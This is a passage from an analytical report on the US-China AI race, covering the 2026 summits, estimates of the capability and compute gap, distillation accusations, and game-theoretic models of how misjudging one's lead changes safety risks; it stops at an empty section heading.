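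President Trump reached the same conclusion about China two months later. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each side saw the other's interest in limits as the tactic of a country that is behind. They can't both be right about who is behind, and both may be wrong about the motive, since a country can want limits because it is worried about the technology. If Beijing treats every American warning about AI as a ploy, it will also ignore the accurate ones. According to Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), China's position is that the Americans are welcome to slow down if their own AI frightens them, but that China will not.

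Another belief is that American technology may be a trap. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips because they had to pass through the United States first. The chips were sent that way for a tariff and testing, but a Chinese security official has no easy way to confirm that those were the only reasons.

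Beijing could also mistake American policy for a single plan, though the H200 reversals suggest it is less organised than that. Chinese officials see divisions inside the administration behind the latest restrictions, says Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If she is right, they are avoiding the error in Jervis's hypothesis that governments overestimate how coordinated their rivals are.

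Some writers in China's official press describe the security dilemma. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington it needs more restrictions. The magazine publishes in English for foreigners, so the essay is better evidence of what Beijing wants Americans to think than of Beijing's own views.

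### What the 2026 summits produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump uses the phrase for AI of every kind, so an American official who says "SI" does not necessarily mean superintelligence. Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology to China, because America was at least a year ahead.

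China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Xi and Trump agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Beijing Review wrote that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other", which is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to share.

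The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the overall relationship.

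The American account, which Bessent gave in a television interview, was more specific. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The White House had not yet published a summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the summit. China's summary did not mention chips.

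None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Both could keep every promise and still race to build AGI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. The meetings are therefore weak evidence about whether either country is racing, although the new channel could help each side ask about a worrying move before reacting to it.

### What would settle the question

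The best evidence would be a record of what Chinese leaders tell each other about AGI. Without one, ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical centralisation of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. Several more specific observations would help:

- **Chips:** Beijing gathers its scattered chips into a few very large clusters and hands them to one or two developers. Letting in every foreign chip on offer would also suggest haste.
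- **Publication:** Several laboratories stop releasing weights, and their researchers stop publishing, at about the same time. One company closing a model in order to charge for it would mean little.
- **Targets:** Ministries begin to judge officials by how capable China's models are. If they instead define the 70% in AI Plus and report progress towards it, adoption is probably still the real goal.
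- **Safety checks:** The government exempts frontier developers from its reviews. If it started to review models during training, before any release, that would be good evidence against a sprint.

Any one of these signs could have another explanation, but three or four within a few months would be hard to explain without a sprint. But they would appear only some time after the decision to start one.

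Chinese analysts could apply the same list to the United States. They would look for federal money going directly to AGI, government control of the leading laboratories, and a lasting ban on chip sales.

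## Do states overestimate their position in AI?

A government that understands its rival's aims can still be wrong about who is ahead. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described officials who had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. In September, President Trump said the American lead was a year or more. By the best public measure that summer, it was four to five months. Governments have reasons both to overestimate and to underestimate their position, and the American reaction to Chinese models since 2025 shows at least as much alarm as overconfidence.

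### Why position is hard to know

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. The Modern War Institute at West Point thinks that an advance in AI is unlikely to leave any such trace. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts also can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles. A country can run a million copies of a model, but analysts would learn little from that number about what the model can do.

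Analysts rely instead on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, which often give conflicting results. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a contest in which people judge the code models write for web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder. An official who saw only one of these results would think China was either ahead or far behind, depending on which one it was.

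Companies also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins for Kimi K3 over Fable 5 among the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, so Moonshot does not seem to have chosen the list to hide defeats. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use.

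One reason for such a difference is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a public test or on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. The private tests may also cover harder subjects, so training on test questions may not explain the whole difference. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, has since rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

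A state could also fake its progress. Missy Cummings, who wrote the essay "The AI that Wasn't There" for Perry World House's *Policy Roundtable* on AI and international security, has warned of this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes her as saying that "the perception of AI prowess may be just as important as having such capabilities". Suppose Sudria films a swarm of drones that seem to choose their own targets, but people off camera are steering them. Norland sees the film, concludes that it has fallen behind, and spends heavily to copy something that Sudria doesn't have. This trick works better with weapons, which outsiders rarely get to examine, than with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

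A company's best model may also be unreleased. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. During those months, any ranking of publicly available models understated the American position.

A government could be right that its models are the best in the world and still expect too much of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, which included the two best models on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

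### How far ahead is the United States?

#### Model capability

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a country 7 points behind is about six months behind.

Another way to measure the lag is to count the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The table shows the lag by both methods on the days three leading Chinese models came out.

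| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points | Lag at 14 points a year | Time since an American model first matched the Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 6.9 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

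The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. At the extremes, the two models could be level or 11 points apart, equivalent to more than nine months. In an analysis of models up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that China had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The table's one-month gap for R1 is shorter than that minimum. Epoch AI has since recalculated its scores, and a change of about three points is enough to move the date when an American model first matched R1 from September to December 2024.

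Converting points to months also assumes that progress keeps a steady pace. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is almost 17 points above Kimi K3, or 14 months of progress at the usual pace. But an American model first matched Kimi K3's score in March, only eight months earlier. The second figure is lower because American models had improved faster than the old trend. Both figures are probably too high, because they leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. Trump's claim of a year or more is therefore defensible if the lead is converted from points, but looks too high if it is measured from the date an American model matched Kimi K3.

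Other estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI vary just as much. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months without explaining how it reached that figure. Stanford University's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" and put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026).

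A small lead in score can mean a lead of several months. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 was only 3.3% ahead of Kimi K3 in July, but an American model had first matched Kimi K3's score more than four months earlier.

#### Computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger, roughly seven to one by Kahl's figures. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and China in a similar ratio since 2022. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

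That makes Colossus 2 about 14 times as large. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Horinger grew at that rate, it would need about three years to reach Colossus 2's current size. This compares two sites, not two countries, and Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or obtain them illegally. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A government therefore can't be sure how many chips its rival has, even though chips are physical objects.

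#### Adoption

China may be ahead in putting AI to use. The Cipher Brief cites more than 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and China's 54% share of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. But nobody has combined such figures into a common scale. A person may download a model and never use it, and many factory robots repeat one movement without any advanced AI.

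An American official can therefore truthfully claim that the United States is four months ahead, three years ahead, or simply behind, depending on the measure. The choice of measure should depend on what the official fears. Models and chips matter most in a race to AGI, while factories and robots matter more in a long industrial competition.

### What the distillation accusations imply

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though China has much less computing power. One possible explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

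Sources disagree about how much distillation helped. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the United States is further ahead at making new discoveries than the scores suggest. A company that learns from a rival's model can follow closely behind it, but needs other methods to overtake it. But a hacker can do the same damage with a distilled model as with the original, so the measured gap is still the right one for judging what China can do today.

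Suppose Chinese models are four months behind American ones, and would be ten months behind without access to American outputs. An American planner who dismisses them as copies and assumes a ten-month lead will overestimate it by six months for as long as the copying continues. If American companies stopped the copying, a planner who still assumed a four-month lead would underestimate it. NDTV reports that some observers saw Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy. If they are right, blocking access would widen the gap by less than American officials hope.

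### Why a state might think it is further ahead than it is

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that mentally healthy people tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects, and that these illusions influence leaders' decisions about war. In experimental wargames that he and his colleagues reported in 2006, players were overconfident about their chances, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Real governments might do better than the players because they have intelligence agencies to correct them, or worse because their generals and ministers have careers at stake.

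Before many wars, both governments expected to do well. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, at least one of them must be wrong. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon argued that even reasonable leaders can disagree this way, because each state knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. They can't settle the disagreement by talking, because a state that reveals a secret strength may lose the benefit of it, and claims made without proof are hard to believe when both sides have an obvious reason to lie.

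AI companies and governments keep many such secrets. Suppose the best public models of Norland and Sudria are equally good, and each country also has a secret model that is six months more advanced. Each compares its own secret model with the other's public one and concludes that it is six months ahead, when in fact the two are level. A good spy would correct this mistake, but would help less with the kind Johnson describes, because an overconfident leader can find reasons to doubt the spy.

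Some of the error comes from contractors and officials, who have little incentive to expose a system's weaknesses. A contractor that wants a military order will show its system in the conditions that suit it best, and the official who championed the purchase has little reason to ask how it performs in others. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that systems that excel in controlled settings often fail against an enemy who is trying to break them.

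Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. Within a day of Kimi K3's release, independent testers had begun finding its weaknesses. The academics and competing engineers who would gladly look for faults in a secret military model aren't allowed to see it. AI Prospects adds that secrecy within a government keeps its own analysts from checking classified claims, or even knowing everything their side knows.

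### Why it might think it is further behind

An agency that reports a comfortable lead gives its government a reason to cut the agency's budget. During the missile gap, the American Air Force produced the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, which gave the government no such reason. Companies can also gain from alarm. Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies that lobby over China with earlier groups that had inside knowledge of a foreign threat and an interest in exaggerating it. NDTV reported that, after Kimi K3 came out, the White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing its companies down with excessive regulation.

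Americans with no financial incentive to worry about China also do so, though. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China before they would consider slowing AI development. None of them had a clear answer when asked how large the lead should be. Its author, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

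China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Stories of Chinese researchers leaving America for home are also misleading. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian has a motive to stress the American lead, because Qian wants it to be easier for the United States to slow down, but these figures are specific enough to check.

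A state can also overrate both its own technology and the threat from its rival. Norland's navy might believe that its new AI can find Sudria's submarines, when most of what it detects is whales. If the navy then assumes that Sudria will soon have a system just as good, it overestimates both its own AI and the danger to its own submarines, though it may still be right about who is ahead. Both errors help contractors, whose sales pitch is that the product works and that the enemy will soon have one.

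### The reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days, the value of American technology companies had briefly fallen by hundreds of billions of dollars, and politicians were comparing the release to Sputnik. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup’s low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) reported that the writer Azeem Azhar thought R1 had shattered "Western assumptions of technological primacy".

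Those assumptions do seem to have been too optimistic. According to The Cipher Brief, people once took an American lead of more than a year for granted. On the index, R1 was only 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

But OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. When o3 was released in April, it scored 147.1, which was 7.3 points more than R1, or just over six months of progress. OpenAI may have improved o3 between the announcement and the release, so the lead in January was perhaps a little smaller. Even so, an American who counted o3 would have put the lead close to its long-run average of seven months, so R1 changed people's beliefs about the lead much more than the lead itself.

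Two later releases caused similar alarm. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, and Azhar compared it to Yuri Gagarin's flight into space. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 on the index when the best American model had 147.5, and it was six months behind. A year later, headlines announced that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead, but it was still more than four months behind.

Many Americans probably overestimated their country's position in AI before R1 was released, and within a week some had begun to underestimate it. These were investors, politicians and writers who reacted publicly. American intelligence agencies may have been calmer, but their views at the time are not public.

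### The Chinese military's view of AI

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, looked for the same mistake in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the army's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military uses of AI.

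Some were very hopeful and predicted that AI would first advise commanders, later write whole battle plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. AI had already beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam, so perhaps it could soon surpass most commanders. One article compared today's military problems to the horse manure that once filled the streets of London, a problem that nobody solved but that disappeared when people bought cars.

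Other articles raised many doubts. They warned that battlefield data are incomplete and unsorted, and that the enemy falsifies some of them. They also warned that unmanned weapons might slip out of control or start a war by accident, and that AI could speed up the fighting until political leaders could no longer follow it. Takagi concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of the limits of AI, and even of the chance that its reforms rested on an overestimate. It was betting on AI anyway, because it hoped to design a new kind of war and make the United States fight on the PLA's terms.

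Early bets on new military technology have both failed and succeeded. In the 1920s, followers of the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet wrongly thought that bombing cities would win wars by itself. In the same decade, German officers bet on tanks while the technology was still young, and in 1940 Germany beat France, which had more and better tanks.

The study is good evidence that Chinese officers can discuss the weaknesses of AI in print, which counts against the idea that secrecy has silenced every critic. It is weaker evidence of what the generals believe, since an official newspaper publishes what the Party wants officers to read. AI has also advanced so much since 2023 that the optimists may turn out to have been closer to the truth. Takagi asked whether the PLA overrates the technology, not whether it overrates China's position, and an army could overrate AI while knowing that its rival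 is ahead.

### Does racing itself cause the mistake?

No study has shown that racing makes a state overestimate its position. Johnson used wargames to test whether overconfident people attack more, but he did not test whether competition makes people overconfident. Fearon explained how both sides can be too optimistic before a war, but his argument applies to any rivals with secrets, whether or not they are racing. In the missile gap, the United States had underestimated its position when it rushed to build missiles.

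A race could plausibly make states overestimate their position, because it tends to increase secrecy, which shuts out critics and leaves each side comparing its hidden models with the other's public ones. It could also make them underestimate their position, because it increases the rewards for claiming that the country is losing. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

To find out, a researcher would need governments' own estimates, with dates and probabilities. For example, an American agency might forecast a 20% chance that a Chinese model will match today's best American one within six months. After a few dozen such forecasts, the researcher could check how often China caught up sooner than the agency expected, much as Wohlstetter checked predictions about Soviet missiles. If China kept catching up early, the agency was overestimating the American lead. Comparing forecasts from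 before and after the start of a sprint would show whether racing had made the error worse. Governments will probably keep such estimates secret for decades, but they could score the forecasts themselves.

Researchers could run a quicker test by giving two groups of officials the same incomplete evidence about two countries' AI programmes, telling only one group that the countries are racing, and asking both groups which country is ahead and by how much. Comparing the answers would show whether the idea of a race distorts people's judgement, but not how years of secrecy and lobbying affect a ministry's judgement.

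The true gap is easier to measure. Independent testers could run both countries' best models, including unreleased ones, on the same private tasks. If American companies ever blocked distillation, the lag over the following year would show how much Chinese developers had depended on it.

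## How wrong beliefs about position change the risks states take

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race. Guarding against one of them, loss of control, makes another, being overtaken, more likely, because safety tests take time that a rival may not spend. How careful a state can be without being overtaken depends on how far ahead it is, but it has to decide based on how far ahead it thinks it is. Most mathematical models of an AI race are about this choice between safety and speed.

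### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | Capability: how good a team is at building AI |
| *s* | Safety: the team's precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
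| 1 − *s* | The probability that the team's AI causes a disaster if the team wins |
| *e* | Enmity: how bad a rival's safe victory is, from 0 (as good as one's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |
| Δ | The leader's capability minus the follower's |

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a team that leads by 0.4 in capability can choose 0.4 more safety than its rival and still tie.

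Suppose there are two teams and both know the lead, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to the follower. So the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes the leader if

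*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/*e* and still win. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, it can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.4 and the highest enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls by half, the leader chooses 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a state can use the time its lead gives it to work on safety. But in this version of the model, both teams know exactly how long the lead is.

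### What happens if the leader is wrong

The following illustration adds false beliefs to the model, which Armstrong and colleagues did not do. Norland leads Sudria by 0.4, and enmity is 1. Norland may be wrong about its lead, and it bases its safety level on the lead it thinks it has. Sudria knows the true lead and can predict what Norland will do.

| Lead Norland thinks it has | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
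|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Norland | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 (correct) | Norland | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.45 | Sudria | Just under 0.05 | Just over 95% |
| 0.7 | Sudria | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 0.9 | Sudria | Just under 0.5 | Just over 50% |

If Norland thinks its lead is only 0.1, it drops most of its precautions to hold off Sudria, even though Sudria can't challenge it. Norland still wins, but the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

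If Norland wrongly thinks its lead is 0.7, it takes too much care to win. Sudria can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it does so because losing is worth nothing to it. Norland is more careful than it would have been had it known its real lead, but the world is in more danger because Sudria builds the AI.

A small overestimate is the most dangerous. If Norland thinks its lead is 0.45, Sudria has to give up nearly all its precautions to overtake Norland, and it is willing to. A very large overestimate lowers the risk of disaster, because Sudria can then win while keeping more of its precautions. In this example, overestimating the lead makes disaster more likely only if Norland thinks its lead is less than twice its true size.

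Norland would see these errors differently from everyone else. If it overestimates its lead at all, it loses, which at this level of enmity it considers as bad as a disaster, whereas underestimating its lead leaves it at least some chance of a safe victory. A government that thinks this way will prefer the lowest credible estimate of its lead and so take fewer precautions. Estimates of the American lead vary so much that such a government could easily choose a low one.

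Risk jumps from 60% to 95% because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In a real race, luck would matter too.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

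Ignorance is safe in this model because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners on safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading laboratories know far more about what they can achieve with their money and chips, so they have mostly lost the protection that ignorance gave.

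Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. In their version, the state with the better performance is more likely to win but may not. Performance is again capability minus safety. How much a small difference in performance matters depends on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

Probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × state 1's lead in performance)).

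With a performance lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. Decisiveness measures how reliably the better performer wins, whereas a decisive advantage is a prize for winning.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win them. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much faster extra effort would produce a bomb, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret.

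Revealing each side's capabilities has two opposite effects in the model. States that learn they are far apart relax, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that learn they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when the race is highly decisive. In one plotted case with high enmity, it was safer for both states to know both capabilities when *m* was below about 6. Above that, it was safer for each to know only its own.

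They illustrate this with four historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full view of a close competitor, and a space race followed. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, and its rivals did not race to match it. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty against building their own bombs. In the late 1950s, Americans privately believed they were far behind in missiles and built hundreds. The last case fits only partly, because the build-up continued after officials knew that the United States was ahead.

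Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, concluded instead that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. They modelled two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The more AI capabilities outrun safety research, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If that danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, holding back to let safety catch up is an equilibrium, but both racing flat out is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. When companies can hide their latest capabilities for a while, one that cheats can build up a larger lead before the other responds.

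The models differ on secrecy because they describe different kinds of race. In the first two, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each side watches the other and can stop holding back if the other cheats, so openness helps. The real competition between the United States and China lasts for years and gives each side many chances to respond, which favours openness. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to it, although they wrote about companies. But openness would be most dangerous shortly before AGI, if both governments knew they were nearly level and thought a few weeks could settle the race.

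### Thinking oneself the safer developer

A state can also be wrong about how careful its rival is. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two states deciding whether to deploy an AGI that may cause a disaster. The disaster would hurt both states equally, whichever caused it. Tan found that the size of the disaster made no difference to the decision.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other state. Deploying lowers a state's payoff by 10. The AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which lowers each state's payoff by 1,000. A state that deploys expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. If it waits and its rival deploys an equally risky AGI, it expects −200. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss. The expected loss from disaster, 200, is in both totals and cancels out. Tan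 calls this set of conditions the "suicide region".

The cancellation depends on a belief about the race, because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that neither state gains or loses if neither deploys. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −200*q*, and deploying is better only if *q* is more than 65%. A state that puts *q* at 90% when it is really 30% will deploy, with an expected payoff of −130, when waiting would have had an expected payoff of −60.

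Tan also considers a state that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 60%. The state now expects −400 if the rival deploys, which makes deploying first more attractive by an extra 200. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so people who are more worried about AI may be more eager to race. Even if a safe AGI were worth nothing, the state in this example would deploy against a rival that was certain to deploy. It would also need less evidence that its rival was racing, since the threshold for *q* falls from 65% to about 33%.

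If the United States and China each think they are the safer developer, at least one of them is wrong, but both have an extra reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning among company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have justified building advanced AI partly by their competitors' faults. Sharing the prize would help, and if the loser received half of it, neither side would gain by being first.

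### Agreements that states miss

A false race belief can also cost a state an agreement that it would have liked. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country at the normal pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone pays when

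(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If this is true, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither accelerated. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, the game is more like Jervis's stag hunt, and each country wants to hold back as long as the other does.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. The left-hand side is then 24. If *c* is 40, two countries that hold back get 60 each, and two that accelerate get 20 each. A country does better to hold back if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the other will accelerate. If each wrongly puts that chance at 50%, both accelerate, each gets 20 instead of 60, and each will think it was right about the other.

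Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when self-interest would lead two states to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses is safe but more likely to be overtaken. The result depends mainly on how bad the states think losing control would be, compared with the value of winning:

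- If both think it would be bad enough, both pause.
- If both care more about winning, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other uses the chance to catch up.

Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, and so does a smaller prize for building it. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause now, but that the room is growing as people worry more about AI. They cite open letters from experts and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The letters and the poll are reasonable evidence of what Western experts and the American public think. But the model depends on the beliefs of the leaders who would order a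 pause, including those in Beijing, and neither source measures these beliefs.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that two well-informed states would both prefer not to start one. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to be racing. Checks on an agreement could therefore be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

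The 89% depends on racing together being almost as bad as being the only one to hold back. If a state values racing together at 5 instead of 1, perhaps because it thinks it would win, the threshold falls to about 62%. If it also values holding back alone at −100, because it fears conquest, the threshold falls to about 7%. The argument is meant to persuade Aschenbrenner's readers, but they would probably choose numbers closer to these and so find it less persuasive than others would.

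Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. But if the true chance of China building one were 5%, the United States would be taking a 10% risk to avoid a 5% one.

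Misjudging position can also prevent an agreement. Suppose Norland and Sudria are equally likely to win a prize worth 100, and the added danger of racing is as bad for each as losing 20. They could agree to share the prize and get 50 each. Racing gives each an average of 30, so both should accept. But if each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each values the race at 55 and refuses.

States that want an agreement still need a way to check that others are keeping it. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare largely because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn how to win a war. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence avoids most of this problem, because building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see and that states could keep separate from their military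 systems. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder. Inspectors would probably also need to go inside the data centres to find out what the chips were doing, which would bring back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

### What the models assume

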